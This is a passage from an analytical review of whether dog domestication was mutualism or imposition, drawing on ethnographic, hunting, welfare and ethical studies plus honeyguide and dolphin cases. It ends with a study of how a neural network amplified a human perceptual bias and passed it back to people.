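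### Thousands of paragraphs about dogs

The widest comparison is *Dog-Human Coevolution* (Chambers, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020). The team used the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies (written accounts of how particular peoples live). Within the archive, they worked from a standard sample of 186 societies that anthropologists chose partly to limit the effect of historical ties between cultures. They searched for words such as "dog", "puppy" and "mongrel", read all 15,547 paragraphs returned, and coded about 8,000. Their statistical analysis covered accounts of 144 cultures by 844 ethnographers. These cultures lived mainly by hunting, herding or farming for their own needs.

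They gave each ethnographer's account three scores, adding a point for every item the account mentioned. The score for dogs' use to people has 14 items, including hunting, herding, hauling, guarding and barking at strangers, but also eating dogs, trading them and wearing their skins. The score for people's use to dogs has nine items, including feeding, shelter, affection and treating illness. The score for dogs as persons has 11, including naming dogs, calling them kin, believing they have souls and mourning them.

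Most accounts scored low. The averages were 1.5 for dogs' use to people, 1.2 for people's use to dogs and 0.6 for dogs as persons. The three scores were correlated, at 0.66 to 0.77, partly because they share items, such as a dog sleeping beside a person, which adds a point to all three. After Chambers and colleagues removed the shared items, the correlations were still 0.56 to 0.63. Ethnographers who described dogs as useful therefore also tended to describe people looking after them.

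The team then used regression to estimate how each score varied with each feature of the society, holding the other features constant. Their model uses a logarithmic scale, so one more unit of a feature with coefficient β multiplies the expected score by e^β. (The paper incorrectly describes β as an amount added to the score.) For accounts that mention ties between women and dogs, the coefficient for how useful people are to dogs is 0.819, so the expected score is about 2.3 times as high (e^0.819 ≈ 2.3). The table converts the main coefficients this way.

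| Feature | Dogs' use to people | People's use to dogs | Dogs as persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step hotter, on an eight-step scale | × 0.76 | × 0.79 | × 0.71 |
| One unit more hunting, with less farming and fewer people | × 1.19 | × 1.21 | × 1.12 (not significant) |
| One step more dependence on livestock | × 0.92 | × 0.89 | × 0.85 |
| Account mentions ties between dogs and men | × 1.55 | × 1.37 | × 1.63 |
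| Account mentions ties between dogs and women | × 1.55 | × 2.27 | × 3.20 |

Chambers and colleagues had predicted that dogs would be less useful in hot places, because dogs use more energy for their size than people do and overheat easily when they run. The trend has exceptions, such as the Jivaro of the South American tropics, who value dogs highly.

All three scores rose with the level of infectious disease up to a point, then fell. Based on the coefficients, they peaked where disease was 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations above the sample's average. Chambers and colleagues suggest that people accept the risk of catching infections from dogs until it grows too large. This is speculative, because their measure covers infectious disease in general, not specifically the diseases that dogs carry.

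The result for hunting agrees with the idea that people and dogs became hunting partners, but other evidence conflicts with it. *The Welfare of Dogs as an Aspect of the Human–Dog Bond* (Verbeek, Majure and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 124 societies in which people had closer bonds with herding dogs and cared for them better, while the opposite was true of hunting dogs. Both findings could be right, because Chambers and colleagues measured how much a society depended on livestock, not whether its dogs herded. They also counted hunting together as a benefit to the dog, which raises the score for people's usefulness to dogs among hunters. When the shared items were removed, the link between hunting and that score fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

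### Women and dogs

In the table, ties with women and with men were associated with the same increase in dogs' usefulness to people, but ties with women were associated with much larger increases in care for dogs and in treating them as persons. A nineteenth-century traveller, for example, wrote that Munduruku women in Brazil suckled newborn pups and kept them in their hammocks with the children. Among the Saami of northern Europe, a few women kept the breeding female dogs and gave the puppies to their relatives.

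Chambers and colleagues conclude that women had a disproportionate influence on the coevolution of dogs and people, but their data do not establish which came first. Women may have drawn dogs into family life, or dogs that already lived in the house may have spent more time with women because women did more of the work there. The measurement is also partly circular, because an ethnographer who spent time watching women with dogs would have seen feeding and petting, which raise the score.

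### What ethnographies can show about evolution

The university's press release, *Women influenced coevolution of dogs and humans* (2021), presents the study as evidence that dogs and humans "chose each other", against the older theory that people sought out wolf pups. The data cannot settle this, because the ethnographers described societies of recent centuries, whose dogs had been domestic for thousands of years. A woman nursing a puppy in Brazil is little evidence of who approached whom in Ice Age Eurasia, and if anything her behaviour resembles the adoption of pups proposed by the older theory.

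The scores also don't measure gains such as how many children people raised or how many pups survived. Eating dogs adds a point to the score for dogs' use to people, just as guarding does, so a society could score highly on both dogs' use to people and people's use to dogs while killing many of its dogs. A zero means only that the ethnographer did not mention a practice. Longer accounts scored higher, and the team had to adjust for that.

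The archive is much better evidence that dogs have changed human customs, which is one way people could have changed because of dogs. Copper Inuit hunters in Canada relied on dogs to find seals' breathing holes in the ice and to haul sledges. The Warlpiri of central Australia call dogs by kinship terms and, according to one anthropologist, regard them as morally closer to human than foreigners are. These customs could not exist without dogs. They may also have affected which people had more children, but an ethnography of one generation cannot show whether they did.

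The Nuaulu of Indonesia name no animals except dogs, yet they may leave an injured or unsuccessful hunting dog to die of neglect.

### Hunting with and without dogs

Hunting is one of the few activities in which researchers have tried to measure what people gain from dogs. *Hunting with Dogs in Nicaragua* (Koster 2008) studies Mayangna and Miskito hunters using optimal foraging theory, which compares the food a hunter gets with the time it takes. Dogs find animals that a person would miss, but they also take up time, because the hunter has to catch up with them before he can tell what they are chasing, and sometimes the prey is not worth having.

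*Patterns associated with hunting with dogs* reports that hunters in Koster's study encountered eight times as many agoutis, which are large rodents, with dogs as without them. Counting encounters alone exaggerates the benefit, because hunters also spend time chasing each animal. Suppose, using invented chase times, that a hunter finds an agouti every eight hours without dogs and every hour with them, and always catches it after an hour's chase. Dogs would raise his catch from one agouti every nine hours to one every two, or 4.5 times as many. If dogs made each chase last two hours, he would catch one every three hours, or three times as many as without dogs.

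Mayangna and Miskito hunters catch about 85 per cent of their mammals when hunting with dogs. A renowned dog can sell for roughly the price of 45 kilograms of meat, so buyers evidently expect a good one to repay its cost. Hunters in north-eastern Brazil told researchers that dogs could triple the catch, though this was their impression and not a count. Among Bofi foragers in Central Africa, the effect of dogs on returns varied with the prey and the hunting method, according to a study by Karen Lupo cited by Chambers and colleagues. No single estimate of a hunting dog's value could apply to every society, let alone to Ice Age reindeer hunters.

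Dogs can help hunters catch more meat now but leave less game for later. In one Amazonian community, cameras took 20 per cent more photographs of the hunted species where people did not hunt with dogs, according to *Using camera traps to enhance community‐based management of subsistence hunting*. The comparison used only 20 cameras, and the two areas were on opposite banks of a river and may have differed in other ways. In Nicaragua, dogs may instead reduce pressure on more vulnerable animals by directing hunting towards agoutis, which breed fast.

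### Guards, bites and rabies

Dogs are good sentries. They wake more easily than wolves and sleep more lightly than people. Each Rwala Bedouin household in the Middle East kept at least one watchdog by its tent to guard against predators and thieves, although the Rwala considered dogs unclean and fed them by throwing scraps. Field studies have also found that livestock dogs can substantially reduce losses to predators.

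Chambers and colleagues nevertheless found no link between how much use people and dogs made of each other and rates of theft, assault, homicide, trespass or warfare. Dogs scored slightly higher as persons in societies with more warfare (p = 0.023). The team also report that dogs scored lower where trespassing was common, but that result does not meet their own threshold for significance (p = 0.108). Even if the warfare pattern is real, it could mean that people in dangerous places value dogs for security, or that some third feature of those societies affects both.

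The harms from dogs are easier to count than the benefits, at least in India. People there suffer an estimated 20 million dog bites a year, and rabies kills 18,000 to 20,000 people, about 35 per cent of reported rabies deaths worldwide, according to *Changes in free-roaming dog population demographics and health*. Dogs transmit 99 per cent of human rabies cases. They also kill sheep, goats and donkeys. In Kenya's Turkana District, close contact with dogs has given people the world's highest rate of hydatid disease, which is caused by a dog tapeworm.

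These costs often fall on people who get little in return. A herder may lose sheep to a stranger's dogs, and a child may die after a bite from a dog that nobody owns. A net gain for people as a whole could hide such losses.

### Do pets exploit human parents?

The psychologist John Archer challenged the idea of mutual gain in *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997). He argued that it is puzzling in evolutionary terms for people to give food and affection to another species instead of their own relatives. He proposed that pets manipulate responses that evolved for human relationships, above all those between parent and child. Infant-like features attract people at first, and owners then attribute human thoughts and feelings to the animal, which keeps the relationship rewarding.

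MacLean and Hare claim that dogs hijack the human bonding system, which leaves open whether owners benefit. The claim that pets are social parasites goes further, because in ecological terms it is true only if owners end up with fewer surviving descendants. Owners' affection for their pets is not evidence against it, since a warbler is presumably just as eager to feed a cuckoo chick.

One reply to Archer's argument is that dogs have brought people advantages. The anthropologist Pat Shipman has argued that close connections with animals, including dogs, significantly influenced human evolution. Fall and colleagues, the Swedish team that studied dog ownership in twins, suggest that dogs' various roles gave advantages to the groups that had them. This is more plausible for people who use dogs to pull sledges than for city dwellers who keep them as pets. Archer's argument could therefore be right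 about modern pet-keeping but wrong about most of the history of dogs.

Another reply is that pets improve their owners' health. Some studies have linked dog ownership to more exercise, less loneliness and longer life, but others found no link or the opposite. People who choose dogs may also have been healthier to begin with. Fall and colleagues note that people who prefer dogs score higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness than people who prefer cats, and that both traits are associated with longer life. Living longer would raise evolutionary fitness only if it led to more surviving children or grandchildren.

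The twin study supports neither side. It attributed more than half of the variation in dog ownership to genes, and the survival of so much genetic variation suggests that keeping dogs has had at most a weak effect on fitness, good or bad. However, the genes that influence keeping a registered pet in modern Sweden may differ from those that mattered when dogs were working animals.

Gong, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of dog ownership*, later searched for the genes involved. They tested more than 7.4 million variants in 31,566 Swedish twins, then added 65,986 people from Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom. No variant met the usual standard of evidence. The common variants they tested accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in dog ownership among the twins, but only about 2 per cent after they added the other groups, and the true figure for the combined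 sample may be zero.

The gap does not refute the twin study, because twin comparisons also pick up rare variants and the studies defined ownership differently. The twins counted as owners if they had registered a dog, while Norwegian participants only had to say there was a dog in their home. But researchers looking for traces of human adaptation to dogs now have no particular variant to examine.

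### A billion dogs and one puppy

The world has between 700 million and 1 billion dogs, and about 70 per cent of them roam freely, according to Verbeek and colleagues. There are probably only a few hundred thousand grey wolves, so dogs outnumber them by thousands to one. Jaime Chambers, who led the cross-cultural study, treats dogs' numbers as a sign that they have thrived. This is reasonable as a measure of fitness, since the wolves that began living with people have left far more living descendants than those that stayed away. But the ratio overstates the benefit, because people also reduced the number of wolves by killing them and taking over their land.

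The size of a dog population is a poor guide to how individual dogs live. For *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (2016), Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues followed 364 pups from 95 litters on the streets of West Bengal, India. Only 19 per cent were still in the population at seven months, around the age when dogs can first breed. The researchers attributed 32 per cent of the losses to natural causes and 63 per cent to people, through road accidents, beatings, poisoning or taking pups away.

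The 19 per cent figure probably understates survival. When people took a pup away, Paul and colleagues counted it as dead because it had left the local breeding population. They observed that some of these pups became pets, though most were abandoned and starved. From the fifth month, most losses were juveniles that went missing, and many may have moved elsewhere. But in another Indian study, cited in *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format*, a similar 18 per cent of pups survived a year.

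*Fecundity and longevity of roaming dogs in Jaipur, India* estimates that an adult female there has on average 1.33 female pups a year. If 18 per cent of them survive a year, she raises about 0.24 daughters a year and needs just over four years of breeding to replace herself, but a spayed street female in India lives only 3.8 years on average. These figures come from different towns and studies, and female pups in West Bengal survived longer than males, so the true replacement rate may be higher. Still, this rough calculation fits Serpell's point that many free-roaming populations barely sustain themselves without recruits from owned dogs.

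High mortality among pups does not by itself show that dogs are worse off for living with people, because most young die before they breed in any stable population of animals that have large litters. Street dogs seem to accept the risk of living near people, or at least not to avoid it. Females in India often give birth close to people, according to *Denning habits of free-ranging dogs reveal preference for human proximity*, even though people cause many of the pups' deaths. For the mother, access to leftovers may outweigh the danger, much of which falls on the pups.

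Koster's collaborator Tankersley compared isotopes from hunting dogs in Nicaragua and from their owners, and found that the dogs often ate nearly as well, or as poorly, as the people did (University of Cincinnati, 2012). But Koster told the US National Science Foundation that few of the dogs live to eight or nine, because snakes and jaguars kill many of them. Older dogs were more successful hunters. They may have learned with experience, or owners may have taken worse care of unskilled dogs, which then died young. If owners did neglect them, that could have improved hunting dogs as a population while harming the unskilled ones.

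Researchers have paid less attention to what dogs get from the relationship than to what people get. Verbeek and colleagues found 706 publications on the bond between people and dogs from 2012 to May 2023, of which 246 focused on dogs' welfare. Owners' and dogs' characteristics had good and bad effects on welfare. Most of the research concerned pets in Western industrialised countries, so it offers little guidance on free-ranging dogs, which are the majority. The review also left out mental state, one of the five parts of the welfare model it used, so it is a poor basis for judging whether dogs enjoy their lives.

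### Mutualism at different periods

In *Chasing the Tale*, the economists Weimer and Vining (2024) show how a hunting partnership could have benefited both species in the Ice Age. A band of people and a pack of wolves can each share the kill or hoard it. If both share, each gets 2 units of food, and if both hoard, each gets nothing. If only one hoards, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. In a single meeting, each side does better by hoarding whatever the other does, so neither shares.

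Now suppose that after each hunt the same band and pack will hunt again with probability p. Each shares until the other hoards, and hoards from then on. Continued sharing is worth

2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p)

A side that hoards gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. If both sides keep sharing, each gets 2 at every meeting, for an expected total of 2/(1 − p), where p is the chance that they meet again. Sharing is better when p is greater than 1/3, so cooperation could have lasted if the same band and pack met often enough. The economists chose these payoffs for illustration, and no archaeological evidence provides real ones. They also list nine other possible uses for early dogs, including as food, and suggest that taking pups from dens would have been closer to parasitism or commensalism than to mutualism.

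Mutualism is possible for the earliest period, but nobody has demonstrated it. The buried dogs at Bonn-Oberkassel and elsewhere show that some people cared for individual dogs, but not that people and dogs generally benefited from each other. Robert Quinlan, a co-author of the cross-cultural study, described the first stage in a Washington State University article as "symbiotic or commensal", which leaves open whether people gained anything.

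The case that both species benefited is strongest for recent peoples who depended on dogs to hunt or travel, such as the Copper Inuit. Their dogs ate food that people supplied, and the people caught animals they would otherwise have missed. Both probably left more descendants as a result, but confirming this would require comparing these peoples with similar groups without dogs, which are hard to find in the Arctic.

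Dogs today have clearly gained in numbers from living with people, while the net effect on humans is unknown and probably differs from place to place. Weimer and Vining assume that the relationship is now mutualistic. In an Indian town where dogs live on refuse, bite people and carry rabies, it may be closer to commensalism or even parasitism, depending on how much the dogs help by clearing waste and barking at intruders. For a Swedish family with a Labrador, the effect on the number of surviving children may be close to zero, even if the family and the dog enjoy each other's company.

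## Whether mutual benefit rules out imposition

A relationship can be good for an animal and still be imposed on it, meaning that people set the terms and the animal cannot refuse them or leave. A dog that struggles all the way to the vet may be better off for the visit, even though its owner forced it to go. Some writers still think benefit is relevant to whether a relationship was imposed, because animals that gained from living with people had in effect accepted the terms.

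### The bargain argument

The journalist Stephen Budiansky made the best-known case for this in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). According to *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a mostly admiring review in First Things, and Palmer's *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997), his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some wild animals began living near people of their own accord, because they found food and protection there, and gave up some of their natural defences.
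2. They gained from doing so. Domesticated species have multiplied while many wild species have declined, and horses would be extinct if nobody had domesticated them.
3. If animals join people of their own accord and gain from it, people have not imposed the relationship on them.
4. Domestication was therefore a kind of bargain. As the dominant partner, people are responsible for the animals, and they break the bargain if they leave them with less shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild.

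For dogs, the first premise depends on the scavenging hypothesis. If people took wolf pups from their dens, as Serpell thinks, the wolves entered no bargain. Even if wolves did approach people for food, they did not choose to let people decide, thousands of years later, how their descendants would look. Budiansky also argued that people can domesticate only species that are already predisposed to it. That may be true, but a predisposition could simply make an animal easier to control.

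The second premise measures a species' gain by its numbers. Palmer asks whether we would think the human species better off if invaders from space bred huge numbers of people for fat, docility and large babies. He also notes that Budiansky doubted whether domestication had benefited people. In PBS's *The Truth About Dogs*, Budiansky called dogs social parasites, few of which earn their keep. If he was right about dogs, their relationship with people was never a mutualism.

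The argument is more convincing if "chose" is shorthand for natural selection. Nobody planned the early stages of domestication, so it is hard to call them a crime, and the idea of a bargain at least gives people duties. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott proposed a similar "evolved and unspoken social contract", which people break when they treat farm animals as parts of a machine. But Budiansky's appeal to evolution also weakens those duties. The reviewer for First Things complained that if evolutionary forces are as irresistible as he claimed, people are responsible for very little. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Covenant of the Wild*, he even thought that stopping a farmer from docking a lamb's tail was arrogant interference in an evolutionary process.

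### Consent and exit

Palmer, a philosopher, compared the supposed animal contract with the social contract of political theory, especially that of Thomas Hobbes, in which people agree to obey a ruler in return for protection. She accepted that animals, like Hobbes's subjects, had lost some freedom in exchange for security. But the parties to a social contract are free and equal individuals who understand and agree to its terms, which animals cannot do.

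Philosophers have suggested two ways to have a contract without an explicit agreement. Under tacit consent, accepting the benefits of a state counts as agreeing to its rule. Applying this to animals depends on Budiansky's disputed history of domestication. Hypothetical consent is based on what the parties would agree to if they understood the offer. Palmer thought it fairly easy to argue that a pet would accept. This is harder to argue for an animal that people will slaughter, and the answer depends on how one weighs freedom against safety and regular food.

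Palmer's most important objection is that the animals cannot leave. Hobbes allowed subjects to resist a ruler who threatened their lives, but most domesticated animals could not return to the wild even if people let them, because domestication has changed their bodies and behaviour. Palmer compared saying that they consent to saying that she agreed to be human by being born. She concluded that talk of a contract makes domination look like agreement. She did not claim that domestication was wrong, and allowed that its benefits might outweigh its harms.

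The objection applies to some animals more than others, and Palmer made an exception for those that can live ferally. The dingo's ancestors left people and did well. A street dog can leave one household for another, though it probably could not live without people. A pug can neither move itself to another household nor live without people.

A defender of Budiansky could drop the word "contract" and still argue that people have duties to domestic animals. Small children do not agree to their parents' control and cannot escape it, yet parents owe them care. Palmer's later work supports this. In a piece for the website Rorotoko, she observes that nobody expects tourists to rescue the wildebeest that drown each year crossing Kenya's Mara River, but people in Britain were outraged when a herd of domestic horses suffered from dehydration and untreated infections. People's duties to an animal may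 depend on their relationship with it. If so, controlling an animal adds to those duties, whether or not the animal is better off.

### Trust and domination

Palmer borrowed from the anthropologist Tim Ingold the idea that a relationship amounts to domination if one side did not enter it freely and cannot end it. In *The perception of the environment*, Ingold contrasts domination with trust, which combines dependence with autonomy. If I need a friend's help, I can hope for it, but if I force him to help, I am no longer treating him as a friend.

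Ingold thinks that hunter-gatherers relate to the animals they hunt through trust. The Cree of north-eastern Canada, for example, believe that animals offer themselves to hunters, and stay away from those who cause needless suffering, waste meat or kill more than they need. Herders may care for their animals just as attentively, but they decide when each one dies, and they use whips, harnesses and hobbles to overcome resistance. Ingold thinks trust and domination exclude each other, because imposing one's will on an animal denies the autonomy that trust depends on. He does not think that trust is good and domination bad, since trust is risky and can bring chronic anxiety, and domination can include kindness.

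The contrast shows that an animal can be free of human control without gaining anything. A wild animal killed by a Cree hunter has lived free of that control but loses its life, while a herder's sheep live under close control and sheep as a species multiply. The Cree belief that prey offer themselves guides how hunters behave, but it is not evidence that the animals do so. Ingold finds it arrogant to dismiss such beliefs as metaphor. Whether or not the animal offers itself, it is free of the hunter's control because it can run away.

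His division is also too sharp to fit many dogs. When a hunting dog in Koster's study runs ahead after prey, the hunter depends on an animal he cannot direct. Yet he may have chosen its parents, and he can decide whether to feed it that evening.

### Ending domestication or reforming it

The theorist Donna Haraway argues in *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003) that people and dogs became what they are partly through living together, and she rejects the picture of people as makers and dogs as raw material. She describes training with her own dog for agility, a sport in which a handler directs a dog around an obstacle course. A handler who misreads the dog fails, so both have to learn. Haraway does not claim that the partners are equal. She thinks people can use an animal without wronging it, provided they pay attention to it and answer for what they do.

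She is surely right that influence runs both ways, but this is compatible with domination, since guards and prisoners also shape each other's habits.

The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks people should stop breeding domesticated animals. He and Anna Charlton argued in *The Case Against Pets* (2016) that the law treats animals as property, so their interests usually give way to their owners'. He thinks better laws would not be enough, because people have bred these animals to be compliant and to depend on humans for everything. Francione and Charlton live with rescued dogs and think people must care for the animals that already exist. But they would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if every puppy could have a loving home.

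Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka draw the opposite conclusion in *Zoopolis* (2011). They agree that people wronged animals by confining them and breeding them for human purposes. But they argue that when a society has brought a group in by force, as with slavery, the remedy is to make their descendants full members rather than to arrange for them to disappear. They propose a form of citizenship for domesticated animals, with rights to a home, to care and to have their interests count in public decisions. They argue that dependence doesn't rule out citizenship, since everyone depends on others at some point, and that animals, like people with severe intellectual disabilities, can express what they want through those who know them well. Ending domestication would also mean preventing hundreds of millions of animals from breeding, which is itself a drastic form of control.

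Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposal relies on people to interpret what animals want, and those people often have a stake in the answer. Breeding has also shaped what dogs want. A dog bred for friendliness will probably want human company even on poor terms. Donaldson and Kymlicka could reply that upbringing shapes human wishes too, and we still take those wishes seriously. Francione, in turn, has to explain what is wrong with a dependence that does the dog no apparent harm. Evidence that dogs benefit can't settle his disagreement with his opponents, which is about whether it is wrong to create a dependent being for one's own purposes even if its life goes well.

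### Pedigree dogs

Human control over dogs is most obvious in pedigree breeding. Kennel clubs register dogs by descent, and a written standard describes each breed's ideal body. *A new future for dog breeding* (Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues, 2025) traces this system to Victorian Britain, where the first documented dog show took place in 1859. Breeders choose which dogs mate, partly to win prizes from judges who apply the standard. As the clubs closed their registers to outside dogs, each breed had only its founders' genetic variation, which was often small. Breeders reduced it further by having prize-winning males father many litters.

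A simple calculation shows why that is dangerous. Suppose a champion carries one copy of a variant that causes disease only in dogs with two copies. He is healthy, and each of his pups has a one in two chance of inheriting the variant. If a breeder mates two of his offspring from different mothers, neither of whom carries it, there is a one in four chance that both parents are carriers. A pup of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies, so the risk to each pup is

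1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent

If the variant made up 1 per cent of copies in a large population that mated at random, the risk would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Breeders have also selected for bodies that directly cause illness. The American Kennel Club's standard for the English bulldog asks for an "extremely short" face, and flat-faced breeds commonly have breathing, dental and eye problems. The short, rounded skull of the cavalier King Charles spaniel can compress the brain and cause a neurological disease. Many breeds became more extreme while the wording of their standards did not change. Proschowsky and colleagues suggest that when judges compare very similar dogs, the most exaggerated one catches their attention and wins. If so, breeders and judges harmed these dogs unintentionally, but they still controlled the breeding.

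Many of these dogs have regular meals, medical care and devoted owners. By Budiansky's test, a bulldog that struggles to breathe has a fair deal, since it has more shelter and protection than it would in the wild. The arrangement also passes Callicott's test, because the owner treats the dog as one of the family. Both tests concern how people treat an animal once it exists, so neither covers the harm people do by choosing its parents. A breeder who could have produced a healthier dog, and knew it, is open to criticism even if a different choice would have produced a different dog and this bulldog is better off alive than never born.

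Proschowsky and colleagues want to reform dog breeding rather than abolish breeds. They argue that a predictable size and temperament can help people and dogs live together well, and that mixed breeds and fashionable crosses also have worrying health and behavioural problems. They recommend reopening the registers, removing the wording that encourages extreme bodies and selecting against inherited disease. These reforms could greatly benefit dogs, but people would still control dogs' breeding as firmly as before.

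### Honeyguides and dolphins

People also cooperate with wild animals they do not control. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, calls to people and flies from tree to tree towards a wild bees' nest. People drive off the bees with smoke, cut the nest open and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Nobody trains or coerces the birds, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

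Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt to call honeyguides, birds that lead them to bees' nests. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds understand this call as an invitation. On 72 simulated searches of 15 minutes each, they played recordings of the Yao call, words shouted by honey hunters, or another bird's call (Science News, *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*). The Yao call raised the chance of being led by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17 to 54 per cent. Doubling the chance of being led would by itself have raised the chance of finding a nest to only about 34 per cent, so the birds may also have led people more successfully after hearing the call, though 72 searches are too few to be sure. Outside the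 experiment, people who followed a honeyguide found a nest on 73 of 97 hunts.

In 2023 Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood compared the Yao call with the melodic whistle of the Hadza, honey hunters in Tanzania. They made 77 searches in Mozambique and 75 in Tanzania, playing a recording of one of the two calls or of a man shouting his own name. In Tanzania the birds were more than three times as likely to cooperate with the Hadza whistle as with the Yao call, according to the University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds*. In Mozambique they were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. The researchers think that the birds learn the local call, which gives people a reason to keep using it, so nobody had to decide on the convention or enforce it.

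Spottiswoode thinks the birds evolved their guiding behavior by natural selection, possibly over hundreds of thousands of years. If she is right, the birds changed genetically because of people. The partnership is a mutualism without imposition, but it has not been shown to be coevolution in the strict sense, because the known changes in people are customs.

Hunters still have some power over the terms because they decide how much wax to leave. The Yao always leave some, because they believe that an unrewarded bird will lead them to fewer nests or to dangerous animals. *To Bees or Not to Bees* reports that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not as a punishment. Elsewhere, hunters deliberately reduce the bird's share, and Wood told NPR (2016) that the relationship has elements of "both mutualism and manipulation". A bird that gets too little wax can ignore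 people, which limits how far hunters can reduce its share.

People can leave as well, and the partnership has already vanished from many parts of Africa. Honey can supply up to 20 per cent of honey hunters' calories, so leaving would be a serious loss for some of them, but not for others. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey hunters and beekeepers and found that the practice is common there, mostly as recreation for boys who herd cattle.

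In southern Brazil, wild bottlenose dolphins and people fish for mullet together. The dolphins drive the fish towards the shore, where fishers who cannot see far into the murky water wait with nets. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* describes how a dolphin's sudden dive or slap of the head or tail shows them where to cast. The nets break up the school, which makes single fish easier for the dolphins to catch. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* cites research by Cantor and colleagues (2023) in which dolphins were nearly three times as likely to catch fish, and fishers 17 times as likely, when the two acted in synchrony. These ratios may overstate the effect, because synchrony is probably more common when there are more fish to chase.

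The fishers cannot make a dolphin take part. They know individual dolphins and prefer to fish when the "good" ones are there, according to *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins*. They do make rules for one another. Places in the water go to whoever comes first, and a fisher who makes a catch with a dolphin's help must give up his place if others are waiting. Even when both sides are free to leave, they may not both keep benefiting. When fish are scarce or synchrony is low, the partnership may shift towards commensalism, or towards one side stealing the other's catch.

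### When benefit and imposition are alternatives

Animals can gain from people with or without being under their control, as these cases show.

| Relationship | What the animal gains | Who chooses its mates | Can it leave people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeyguides and honey hunters | Wax | The bird | Yes |
| Dolphins and Brazilian fishers | Easier prey | The dolphin | Yes |
| Street dogs and townspeople | Leftovers | Mostly the dog | It can change streets, but rarely live without people |
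| Pedigree dogs and owners | Food, shelter, medical care | The breeder | No |
| Wild prey and Cree hunters | Nothing | The animal | Yes, until a hunter kills it |

Whether domestication must be either "a coevolved mutualism" or "an imposition" depends on how one defines it. Zeder and Purugganan define it as a mutualism in which one partner gains influence or control over the other's reproduction. On their definitions, a domesticated animal benefits and is subject to control at the same time, so domestication need not be one or the other. Lord, Spengler, Kohl and their colleagues require neither benefit nor control, so researchers have to look for each separately and may find both.

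Other definitions do require a choice between mutual benefit and imposition. The archaeologist Frederick Zeuner, whom Palmer cites, described domestication as a symbiosis in which both partners "gain without suffering", which rules out any imposition that causes suffering. Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild, Domesticating Them Not So Difficult* calls domestication necessarily cooperative. If cooperation requires willing partners, animals that people captured and confined would not count as domesticated. The zoologist Juliet Clutton-Brock defined a domesticated animal as one that people breed in captivity for subsistence or profit, with complete mastery over its breeding, territory and food, and she thought that only people benefited. On her view, domestication is an imposition and cannot be a mutualism. Ingold's trust and domination are also real alternatives, but both concern control,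 so evidence that the animals benefited would not help to decide between them.

The phrase can also refer to how domestication began. Whether wolves came to people or people took their pups is a real historical question, but the answer would not settle who had control later.

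## Studies of people and AI systems adapting to each other

The first two of the four questions also apply to AI systems: did the system change because of people, and did people change because of it? AI researchers have an advantage over archaeologists because both changes happen within months and can be tested by experiment.

Most of the research concerns chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. A chatbot adjusts its answers to what the user has written, but much of that adjustment disappears when the conversation ends. When the company trains the model further, the change lasts and reaches everyone who uses the new version. The changes measured in people so far are in judgements, feelings and vocabulary, and none is genetic. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022.

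### A bias that passed from people to a machine and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a small error passed from people to a machine and then to other people. First, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of 300 new arrays.

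The network could do the task well. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on the correct answers, it got 96 per cent right. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, and agreed with the correct answer only 63 per cent of the time. Where answers follow no clear pattern, the best way to match them is always to give the commoner one. Suppose the answers are random except that 53 per cent are "more sad". A network that says "more sad" 53 per cent of the time will match

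0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2 per cent

of them, while one that always says it will match 53 per cent. Glickman and Sharot tried this, and the network called every array "more sad". When they put the same small tilt into otherwise accurate answers, the network's tilt stayed small.

In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more, and each time they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. They switched in 33 per cent of the cases where the network disagreed. They also learned the bias themselves. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, were now "more sad" 56 per cent of the time on average, and 61 per cent in the last of six blocks.

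The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. A second group that learned from the first group's answers was about as biased as the first, and a third group, shown the second group's answers, did not shift its own. People's beliefs about the source of the answers also had an effect. Those who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55 per cent by the last block, as did those who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI.

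Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would grow, level off or fade over many rounds. They also did not establish how long the learned bias lasts. People working alone corrected their own bias with practice, so the learned bias might also fade once people stop interacting with the network.

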